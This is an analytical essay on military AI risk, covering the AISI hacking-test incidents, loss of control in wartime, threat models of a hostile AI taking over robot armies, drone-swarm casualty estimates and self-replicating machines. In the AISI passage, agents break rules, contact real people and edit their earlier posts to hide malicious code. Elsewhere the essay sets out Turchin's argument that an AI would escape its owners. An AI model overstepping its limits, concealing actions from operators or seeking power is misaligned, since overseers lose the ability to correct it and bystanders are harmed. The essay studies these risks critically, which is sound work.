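AISI had also made trouble more likely by giving the agents open access to the internet, switching off the developers' filters against hacking, and not telling the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible without breaking the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't know how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional test.

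The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since it doesn't sell these models and much of its report is about its own mistakes. The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that on 9 October Anthropic described more unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them during regular use. In one case a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the effects were minimal.

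These agents weren't weapons, and we can infer almost nothing from their failure rates about how often a military system would misbehave. They could try one approach after another on the open internet, while an attack drone can do little except fly and explode. Still, the pressures that seem to have made them misbehave are common in war. Military tasks are often very hard because an enemy is trying to make them impossible. Orders are often incomplete, and soldiers fill the gaps by understanding what their commanders would never want. An AI planner told to get ammunition to a besieged unit no matter what might send the trucks through a refugee camp if nobody had thought to forbid it.

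The agents also went unnoticed for three days. AISI stopped them within about an hour of its first alert, which came from its general security monitoring because it had no system built to watch the test as it ran. An army that took three days to notice a problem with its weapons could lose many lives in that time, and it would also have the difficult task of working out whether its own system, a hacker or the enemy was responsible.

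Kempkey and colleagues cite both incidents as cases of loss of control. Eurasia Review places such events low on a scale that ends with a system nobody can ever bring back under control. Eurasia Review's description fits AISI's case better, since people stopped the agents and the agents seem to have been pursuing their assigned task. But when someone challenged the malicious code, the agent at AISI edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent that conceals its actions from strangers to complete a task could conceal them from its operators for the same reason.

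### Does war push states to deploy AI they can't control?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other wars that aren't between great powers make loss of control more likely. Delay does more harm in a war, so an army may deploy an AI system before anyone has made it safe. A government short of people may then give the system access to secret data and the power to issue orders, perhaps without human approval. The fighting also makes problems harder to notice and to trace to the AI. They are harder to stop too, because there may be no authority that can reach the computers and shut them down.

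The war in Ukraine supports the first part of this argument. In June 2026, a Ukrainian developer claimed that ten AI-controlled drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers while cut off from their operators. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Both sides have evidently been willing to do without human approval when they thought it would help them win. But these drones are narrow systems that operate only briefly. They can kill the wrong people, but they can't make long-term plans or take over a headquarters.

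The argument about more capable AI has less support. Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative of their three hypotheses and don't try to quantify the risk. It holds only if weaker states and armed groups can obtain very capable AI, and if making that AI safe reduces its speed or performance. Armies at war might also become more cautious, since an unreliable weapon can lose a battle. The researchers aren't sure that small wars would add much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates.

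The United States provides some evidence for that last doubt. In a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people intend. He ordered the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said that obstacles caused by testing now counted as "operational risks". He justified these changes by a race with rivals, not a particular war, but he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, which suggests that he expects less caution in wartime.

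Thirty days is very little time to test a weapon's AI. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one mission in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, or 100 every day for a month. They would have to repeat the trials for each new model. Hegseth's order also covers software that drafts letters, for which the deadline matters less.

War has led armies to use weapons they couldn't control. At Loos in September 1915, the British army released chlorine gas although the wind was unfavourable along part of the front. Some of the gas drifted back over British trenches, and more than 2,000 British soldiers became gas casualties, though few died. Armies later relied mainly on gas shells, which depended less on the wind. The British had been reckless, but everyone could see where the gas had gone, which gave armies an obvious reason to improve.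 Armies might get no such warning of a hidden fault in an AI system.

### Could a hostile AI take over a robot army?

People often object to fears of hostile AI on the grounds that software has no body. Many writers reply that a superintelligence would invent its own weapons, perhaps tiny machines built from molecules. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, thinks an earlier and weaker AI might not have time for that and would use existing military robots instead. A massacre would also take less intelligence with a large robot army, because the robots would already have software for finding and killing people. Someone would only have to change the instructions about whom to attack.

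Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that almost any sufficiently ambitious goal is easier to achieve with power over possible opponents. An AI's owners would be the first of these, since they could switch it off, so it would have a reason to escape their control. The argument applies to goals without limits in time or space, which a program that guides a drone for ten minutes doesn't have. A system that manages a whole army for years could more plausibly have such goals. Even then, Sienicki and Sienicki point out, not every capable AI must seek power, because that depends on its goals and on the limits its designers impose.

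Hackers might try to seize the same robots. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers broke into a Viasat satellite network and disabled tens of thousands of modems, including some that Ukraine's army relied on. They could reach so many because one network managed them all. An army that updates all its drones through a single network would have the same weakness. But wiping a modem is much easier than commanding a drone. Hackers who wanted to turn 10,000 drones on their owners would need valid codes, suitable targets and software that still worked after they had altered it.

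An army could already have given a hostile AI access to its systems, so the AI might not have to break in. One of Hegseth's projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A hostile AI in that role would still have to deceive people if they approve each attack, but otherwise it could direct the robots until someone noticed. Human plotters who control the AI could use the same access.

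### Fuel, ammunition, repairs and radio links

Any rebel army of machines would soon need power, ammunition and repairs. Turchin estimated that a small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres, so something larger has to carry it near its target. Drones with fuel engines fly much further but need someone to refuel and launch them. Solar-powered drones might recharge themselves, though he thought they would cover only about 10 kilometres a day. Drones that explode on impact can be used only once, and robots with guns need more ammunition. If a tenth of the working robots broke down each week and nobody repaired them, only about a third would still work after ten weeks.

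As in a coup, these limits would matter mainly after the first day. The AI would need electricity, cooling and replacement parts for its computers, all of which people supply. A human dictator who seized power with robots could recruit supporters to do the work. A hostile AI would have to deceive, bribe or threaten people into keeping it running, at least until robots could maintain the power stations and build more robots.

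The AI would also need to communicate with its army. If it ran in a distant data centre, people could jam its signals, cut its cables or bomb the building. It could avoid this by putting copies of itself on the robots, but the largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Smaller versions could keep operating without a connection, but they would be less able to plan or coordinate.

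A radio link lets operators recall a weapon, but it may also let a hacker or a hostile AI send it false orders. Nobody can recall a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia or take it over by radio in flight. As armies build more of these drones in response to jamming, they should worry less about someone seizing them in the air and more about someone corrupting the software before launch.

### How far commanders' interest in control helps

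Military commanders have little use for a weapon they can't control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum also dropped the several layers of review that its predecessor required before deployment. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen argues that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, while Horowitz asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible policy.

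The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. This instruction followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A company's off-switch could leave an army without the system in battle, and a hacker might find a way to use the switch. But without one, the engineers who know a model best couldn't shut it down on their own if it went wrong and the government was slow to act.

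Commanders' interest in control is a strong protection against failures they can see. They will soon stop using a drone that keeps attacking its own side. Their interest in control is a much weaker protection against a system that performs well for years while hiding what it does, because its success would persuade them to give it more authority.

Eurasia Review proposes testing control directly. In its example, an officer orders a logistics AI to stop redirecting shipments, and the screen confirms the order, but a second software agent keeps changing deliveries through another service. Whatever the reason, control has failed. An army could test for this by ordering a stop in the middle of an exercise, then checking the trucks and drones themselves instead of relying on the AI's report. It should also find out whether its soldiers can carry on without the system, because a commander who can't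 do without an AI may hesitate to switch it off.

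## How many people could swarms of armed drones kill?

People could also use robots for mass killing without losing control of them. The 2017 film *Slaughterbots* made this fear famous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came up with the film, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, funded it. In one storyline, the head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone that finds a chosen person and explodes against their head. He claims $25 million worth of drones could kill half the people in a city. In the other, unidentified attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries.

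The film premiered at a UN meeting on weapons in Geneva. Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the Russian ambassador angrily told him such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years, and that many of his colleagues in AI thought the film's sales pitch was real. Russell had come to believe that campaigners were wrong to concentrate on accidental deaths. He worried more that one person could launch a million autonomous weapons at once, since nobody has to supervise each one.

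### Scharre against the film-makers

Paul Scharre criticized the film a month later in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called it great propaganda but "very much science fiction", though he accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes his article, lists the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody can defend against them, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

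Scharre said the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. In an article excerpted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), Russell and his colleagues replied that Britain had every reason to find a defence against German bombers during the Blitz, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. This is a good warning against assuming that a defence will arrive in time. But the Blitz killed about 43,000 people in Britain, or roughly one per sortie, even though a bomber could carry a tonne or more of explosives. Shelters, evacuation and bad aim saved many people whom the air defences couldn't protect.

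The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence, and it doesn't fully support either side. Choussat (2026), in *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, describes miles of netting over Ukrainian roads, which protects vehicles that drones would otherwise hit constantly. But he thinks nets and other defences could never cover a whole city, and jamming, the most important defence so far, does little against autonomous drones. Police also have fewer options than soldiers. Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, pointed out that they can't fire lasers or bullets across a crowded city, or spend a million dollars on each system.

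The film-makers were right that armies would soon buy small attack drones in enormous numbers. But armies have used them mainly to kill soldiers and destroy equipment, and there is no public evidence that any government has mass-produced tiny drones to massacre civilians. Scharre's first objection has therefore held up so far, though a government could use some of the same factories to make either kind of drone.

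Scharre conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell and his colleagues thought terrorists could go much further, because tiny armed drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles. They estimated that Islamic State had a budget of $2 billion in 2015, enough for millions of drones "if they were available on the black market". But no such market exists, and a group that built the drones itself would need a factory, engineers and a way to test them without anyone noticing.

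Terrorists' record so far is closer to Scharre's view. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent ten crude drones against a Russian base, and the two sides disagreed about whether the attack did any damage. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* notes that terrorist groups had rarely used drones in swarms. Money and expertise don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of both, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. A group that got its drones from a friendly government would avoid many of these problems, so state sponsors are probably a greater worry than a secret terrorist factory.

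### What would each death cost?

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) made the estimate of $40 million for 100,000 deaths. He multiplied three numbers:

cost per death = price of a drone × drones needed per death × allowance for delivery

If each drone costs $100, each death takes two drones, and delivery doubles the cost, then killing one person costs $400. At that rate, the $25 million in the film would be enough to kill 62,500 people, or half of a fairly small city.

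Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops drones, had separately estimated that each drone would cost about $200 to make, after $10 million for development. That would double Aguirre's figure. Both estimates are for weapons that nobody has made in quantity. Choussat says the attack drones in today's war cost about $500 each, and a module that lets one follow a target after losing its radio link costs about another $500. So $1,000 is a more realistic price for a drone with even limited autonomy, although mass production could lower it.

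A critic who commented on Aguirre's essay raised other problems. Drones costing $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, and those with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment. The first explosions would warn everyone else, who would need to hide only until the batteries ran out. Choussat answers that drones could land and wait for people to come out, which might leave survivors trapped without food or medical help. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it on a large scale. For days, the drones would have to survive the weather and people trying to destroy them, and distinguish a person from a moving curtain without human help.

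### How many drones does it take to kill one person?

The success rate matters even more than the price. Choussat writes that 75% of drones never reach their targets, so each hit takes at least four drones. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that Ukrainian units had filmed about 820,000 drone hits in 2025, when Ukraine made roughly four million drones. That is a similar ratio, about five drones per hit, and many of the hits were on vehicles and equipment.

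No army publishes the number of drones it uses per casualty, but a rough calculation is possible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If drones caused 70% to 80% of those casualties, Ukraine made 12 to 14 drones for each casualty they caused. Output has grown since then, and if Ukraine really made 10 million drones in 2026 while Russian losses continued at the same rate, the ratio would be 30 to 34 drones per casualty. If a quarter of the casualties died, Ukraine made roughly 50 to 135 drones for each Russian soldier killed by drones.

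These figures probably exaggerate how many drones a massacre would need. They include drones that only carry cameras, intercept other drones or are in storage. Ukraine also aims many of its drones at vehicles, and Russian soldiers have trenches and jammers that civilians lack. But most civilians wounded in drone attacks survive. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 by April 2025, nearly seven injuries for every death.

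One drone can also kill many people. In September 2025, a drone strike on a mosque in the Sudanese city of El Fasher killed more than 70. A drone needs a larger warhead to do this, which makes it bigger, more expensive and easier to shoot down, so attackers can't expect a tiny, inexpensive drone to kill as many people.

Together, these numbers give a wide range of costs. Each row allows the same again for delivery, as Aguirre did.

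| Price of a drone | Drones per death | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 2 | $400 | $40 million |
| $200 (Weaver) | 2 | $800 | $80 million |
| $1,000 | 4 | $8,000 | $800 million |
| $1,000 | 50 | $100,000 | $10 billion |

Aguirre's estimate therefore seems too low for current technology, perhaps by a factor of 20 and possibly by 250. Many governments could still afford $800 million, but very few terrorist groups could, and those groups would have to spend it without attracting attention.

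### Could swarms kill a million people?

Drones would have to kill at least a million people, across several regions of the world, to cause a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition. In 2023, they judged that drones were unlikely to do this in the near future, partly because production was limited. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers around the world would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

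Ukraine alone now claims to make 5,000 times that many attack drones a year, counting drones of all kinds, though Janes probably meant larger military aircraft rather than adapted hobby drones. Maas and colleagues had noted that people bought about five million civilian drones in 2020, and that attacks on a catastrophic scale might become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to weapons. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, or about ten weeks of Ukraine's claimed output. At 50 drones per death, it would take five years of that output. Limited production is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility.

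The other obstacles have changed much less. Most drones in Ukraine still need a pilot, so an army that launched 200,000 at once would need about 200,000 pilots. Autonomy would remove this limit, but drones that choose their own targets are still rare and make many mistakes. Choussat argues that mistakes matter less to an attacker who is willing to kill anyone. Such an attacker does need simpler software than an army trying to spare its own troops, but the drones would still have to find people inside buildings.

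An attacker would also have to get the drones to their victims. Russell imagined a million of them in one shipping container, but each would then have a space only about four centimetres across. Choussat calculated that a container could hold about 83,000 drones of an existing small model. At that density, two million drones would fill 24 containers, which the attacker would have to hide near crowded cities in several parts of the world. An enemy that discovered one container might search for the others or strike first. Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could prepare such a large attack in secret. A major state might manage it, but it would risk nuclear retaliation, and the largest military powers already have more destructive weapons.

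Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, thinks swarms could match the atomic bombs dropped on Japan but not most modern nuclear weapons. A repost of his 2021 article describes this as tens of thousands of deaths. Maas and colleagues give higher tolls of at least 140,000 for Hiroshima and 74,000 for Nagasaki. At Aguirre's success rate of one death for every two drones, a swarm would need 280,000 drones to match the Hiroshima toll and 148,000 to match Nagasaki's.

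Kallenborn's evidence that swarms can grow this large comes partly from light shows. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he notes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, and says the larger group could certainly cause mass casualties if each drone carried a bomb. A Chinese display in 2025 used more than 15,000. But display drones follow planned routes through empty air, and nobody is trying to stop them. A small team can launch thousands of drones together, but making thousands of drones find and kill people in a city is much harder.

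### Turchin's calculation for killing everyone

Turchin considered the most extreme case, in which drones kill everyone on Earth. He rounded the population up to 10 billion and assumed that each drone would kill one person. Small drones with cameras cost about $30 in 2018, so he estimated that the drones would cost $300 billion. This estimate excludes delivery and assumes that no drone fails and nobody has any defences.

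He thought a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost no more than $10. He hoped to show that mass production could achieve this, using a formula in which making 1,000 times as many drones cuts the cost of each by a factor of seven, or about 18% every time output doubles. But he started from the price of toy drones, which can't recognise or kill anyone. He also cited a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put sales in 2020 at around five million. Some forecasts of drone numbers have clearly been much too high, and others much too low. Making 10 billion drones at Ukraine's claimed rate would take 1,000 years.

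Turchin himself thought swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only under demanding conditions:

1. A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
2. Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger ones.
3. They outnumber their targets and can get through defences.
4. Superintelligence arrives at least several years after AI good enough to guide small drones, since it would otherwise be the greater danger.
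5. States build huge swarms during an intense conflict or arms race, and then use them against civilians deliberately, by mistake or because of a cyberattack.

Turchin put the probability of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1%. He didn't calculate this figure or say what period it covers. His scenario involves a delay in superintelligence, the creation of large stockpiles and a mistaken order to attack everyone. If each had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all three would be 12.5%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.1%. Turchin gives no evidence for choosing between these estimates, so his 1% is best understood as a guess that extinction is unlikely but possible.

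He thought it much more likely that drones would add to the deaths in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons. That seems right, because a state fighting for its survival would have fewer reasons to hold back, and its enemies' defences might already have collapsed. But it would then be hard to tell how many of the deaths the drones had caused.

### Are drones weapons of mass destruction?

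Aguirre counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if it lets one person kill a great many others with little support. An ordinary army doesn't qualify, however many people it kills, because thousands of soldiers have to take part. A million piloted drones wouldn't qualify either, but a large autonomous swarm that one person could launch would. Kallenborn also classes armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, arguing that they can be made large enough to exceed any threshold for mass casualties and that they can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

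These labels don't help much in comparing swarms with older weapons. Maas and colleagues cite estimates that a North Korean nuclear warhead costs $18 million to $53 million. If one killed 140,000 people, each death would cost about $130 to $380, slightly less than in Aguirre's optimistic estimate for drones. But these prices leave out the missile and the nuclear programme. Aguirre points out that such programmes cost billions of dollars, while drones use parts that are much easier to buy. Drones may therefore appeal most to a state that can't build a nuclear weapon, even if they cost more per death.

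A nuclear explosion also gives its victims no time to react, whereas people might take shelter after a swarm had killed the first few hundred. But a government might find it easier to decide to use a swarm. Russell observes that a drone attack can grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without any obvious threshold at which everyone recognises a catastrophe. A government that would never order a nuclear strike might therefore send a few drones and gradually add more.

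Biological weapons could be far cheaper than drones. A 1969 UN study that Maas and colleagues cite put the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear ones, $600 with chemical ones and $1 with biological ones. These figures are old and can't be compared directly with a cost per death. A contagious disease also multiplies in its victims, so nobody has to make a separate dose for each person. COVID-19 was associated with roughly 15 million deaths in its first two years. Drones couldn't spread like this unless they, or the factories making them, could build copies of themselves.

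An attacker can't easily control a disease, however, and it may also kill the attacker's own people. Choussat thinks this makes swarms more useful as a deterrent than biological weapons, since a state could threaten one city without endangering itself. But in *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn told The National Interest that swarms make poorer deterrents than nuclear weapons because an enemy can defend against them.

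### Massacres within one country

A government that attacked its own people would avoid most of the obstacles to a global attack. It could launch short-range drones from nearby police stations and army bases, and its victims would have no air defences and no way to retaliate. It might already have their addresses, photographs and phone records. Maas and colleagues say that researchers have neglected the dangers of genocide and mass repression, and Kallenborn warns that some states may want swarms as "genocidal weapons".

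Russell fears that a swarm could kill all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic or religious group. This is compatible with Kallenborn's claim that swarms can't tell soldiers from civilians, because a massacre requires much less judgement than a lawful attack. Fortune (2022) gives the example of software that correctly identifies an enemy tank without detecting that it is next to a kindergarten. A regime that wanted to kill all the young men in a district wouldn't need software that could assess the surroundings of a target. It could use crude estimates of age and sex, and might not care if they were often wrong.

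With autonomous drones, fewer people would also have to agree to the killing. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Its organisers had to persuade or force these people to kill, and the killers often used machetes and clubs. A few thousand people with enough autonomous drones might one day be able to kill as many people as they did. But Rwanda shows that a government doesn't need advanced weapons if enough people will join in, so drones would make the most difference to a ruler whose soldiers would refuse to kill.

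Attacks by piloted drones give some idea of what swarms could do to civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to hunt civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The pilots could see their victims through the cameras and attacked them anyway, so human control did not protect civilians. The drones killed hundreds of people there and made it dangerous to go shopping or wait for a bus, and thousands of residents left. A government could probably use drones to empty a rebellious district or keep protesters off the streets without killing many more people than that.

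## Could military robots build copies of themselves?

No robot can yet build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, and no army has said it is developing one. The idea frightens people because an attacker whose drones could reproduce would need only a few to begin with, rather than the huge stockpile that mass killing with ordinary drones would take.

People use "self-replicating" for different things. A robot might build another robot like itself. An automated factory might build robots and more factories, even if no machine inside it could copy itself on its own. A program might copy itself to other computers, which produces no new hardware. Computer viruses have copied themselves this way for decades, but factories still need people, and robots that copy themselves exist only as simple laboratory demonstrations.

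### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce, despite an apparent logical obstacle. A machine that builds its own copy needs a plan of itself, and if the copy is to reproduce too, the plan must apparently contain a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. His machine has a tape that holds instructions, a constructor that builds whatever they describe, and a copier that duplicates them without interpreting them. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor and copier. The copier then duplicates the tape and gives the duplicate to the new machine, which the old one switches on. The tape never has to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it mark by mark. Living cells do something very similar when they use DNA to make proteins and separately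 copy it for the next cell.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a physical version in which the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up one part at a time and throws it back if it isn't the one specified on the tape. This proves that machine reproduction is logically possible, but it assumes a supply of ready-made parts. A real robot that assembled copies of itself from motors and computer chips in a warehouse would have to stop when the warehouse was empty.

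### How much of itself can a machine make?

In engineering, a replicating system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself. High closure is difficult because every machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of parts, and the machinery for making each kind adds, on average, half a new kind. The first 1,000 kinds require 500 more, those require another 250, and the total eventually levels off at 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9 new ones, the total levels off at 10,000. If each adds one or more, the total grows without limit, and the factory can't achieve full closure at any size.

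A whole industrial economy can make all its own machines, since it made the ones that exist now. Nobody knows how small an economy could be and still do this. Freitas and Zachary report estimates that space factories could make 90% to 96% of the mass they needed and would import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings.

The last few per cent of a self-copying factory's materials are the hardest to obtain locally. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element in its machinery. A factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need almost three tonnes. In either case, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply over 90% of the material. Importing a few rare ingredients could therefore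 be much cheaper than extracting them on the spot.

### A million factories in twenty years

Even small imports can limit growth. Suppose one factory builds a copy of itself every year, and every copy does the same. There would be two factories after one year, 1,024 after ten, and about a million after twenty.

Now suppose each new factory needs one tonne of parts that none of the factories can make, so growth stops if outside suppliers stop delivering them. A million copies need about a million tonnes, half of it in the final year. If the suppliers can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, the number of factories doubles each year for about ten years and then grows by 1,000 a year. After twenty years there are about 11,000 factories instead of a million.

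If each 100-tonne factory needs one tonne of imports, closure is 99%, which is higher than the estimates for space factories. So a machine can be very close to copying itself and still depend completely on whoever makes the remaining parts.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

The most detailed early plan for a self-copying factory came from NASA. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a group of advisers in 1979 considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. They estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while machinery that could also copy itself would need less than 20 years.

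The leaders of a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980 had informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, turned up and insisted that they include it. Four participants, including Robert Freitas, then formed their own team. Their design appeared in the study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited.

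The plan was to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would level the ground, melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the plant's products into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would produce its own weight in machinery every year.

Freitas and Zachary claimed that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years. They assumed that every machine could help build the next copy, and that thousands of machines could work together without losing efficiency. If each factory built only its own copies, there would be 512 factories after ten years, producing about 51,000 tons a year, or about a twentieth of the claimed output. They called their numbers crude estimates, meant to prove a principle.

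The team proposed to start with a laboratory robot that assembled another robot from ready-made sections, such as circuit boards and parts of limbs. Later versions would use smaller and smaller components, and eventually build the machines that make those components. Frosch left in 1981, and NASA never funded the plan.

### What laboratory robots have done since

In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four cubes that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. Each cube already contained a motor and electronics, and people placed new cubes where the robot could reach them. This was roughly what NASA's team had wanted to try first.

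The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, worked on making parts instead. In 2008 one of its 3D printers produced the plastic parts for another. The design could print about half its own components, not counting nuts and bolts, but people had to buy the motors and electronics and put the machine together.

Clumps of living cells have come closer to von Neumann's idea of a machine that copies itself from a sea of loose parts. In 2021 American researchers reported that small clumps of frog cells could push loose cells in a dish into new clumps, which then did the same. The process worked only when the dish was stocked with loose frog cells, and it stopped after a few generations.

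None of these machines could keep reproducing outside the laboratory or workshop. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), a later study of self-expanding industry on the Moon, said most of the remaining progress had to happen in robot automation and 3D printing. Both have improved a great deal, but a robot that can print its own casing still can't make its control chip.

### Grey goo

The most extreme fear about self-copying machines is about ones too small to see. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion copies. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals didn't run out long before then.

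Drexler also warned that tough replicators able to feed on living things might destroy the biosphere within days, a threat he called "gray goo". The magazine *Omni* popularised the phrase later that year. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in a widely read article for *Wired*.

Freitas replied in 2000 by calculating how quickly such machines could consume all life. He assumed that turning living matter into machinery would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, which would end up as heat. If the replicators worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond.

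His calculation is a good answer to the claim that goo could eat the world in days. But twenty months is still a short time in which to invent a defence, and people would have to notice the heat early. Nobody has built even one such machine, though, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that chemistry makes the kind Drexler had in mind impossible. We know from bacteria that microscopic things can reproduce, but that doesn't show that engineers could make metal or diamond versions that spread faster.

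In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines that can survive on their own. A desktop factory could use tiny machines fixed in place, with conveyors carrying parts between them. It would depend on special chemicals and outside power, so it could not escape and consume a forest. Such a factory might make parts for another factory and still be unable to operate without outside supplies. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo" for runaway replicators.

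This removes most of the reason to fear an accident, since nobody would have to build something dangerous to make useful products. Someone could still build goo deliberately, but Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons would be easier to make and more likely to attract investment. They thought military competition over those weapons was the greater danger.

### The robot that didn't eat corpses

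In 2009, a small company was developing the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted it to collect twigs, grass and wood chips, then burn them in an engine that recharged its batteries. They estimated that 150 pounds of vegetation would take it about 100 miles. News reports that July claimed instead that the robot could feed on dead bodies.

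Some journalists took "biomass" to include people. The companies involved replied that EATR was strictly vegetarian and pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime. The robot never entered service.

EATR wouldn't have been able to copy itself either. It would have gathered its own energy, but it couldn't have made even one replacement part, so an army would have had to build every robot itself. An army might well want such a robot because it could patrol for months without fuel deliveries, which would also make it harder to stop by cutting off its supplies.

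### Robots that build robots

Factories are much closer to copying themselves than individual robots are. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots. Freitas and Zachary report that the company expected to need only 100 supervisory staff in the first year, and 200 once output had roughly quadrupled. But the plant relied on other people to mine iron, make chips and build power stations, so it could expand only as fast as the economy around it supplied what it needed.

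In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if robots did all of this work. He assumes that AI can do any cognitive work a person can, and can therefore control robots. He uses US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest an economy can grow by reinvesting its output.

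Physical output could therefore double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Economies grow far more slowly today partly because new factories need workers, a limit that robots would remove. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If the economy reinvested only half its output and used the rest for people's needs, it would still double every 20 months.

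Researchers at Forethought think growth might eventually become even faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion that begins with AI directing human workers, continues with robots that can reproduce without human labour, and ends with factories that place individual atoms. They also consider whether output might double every week. That couldn't last long, because a year of weekly doublings would multiply output about 4.5 quadrillion times, and limits on raw materials, energy or waste heat would have to stop the growth.

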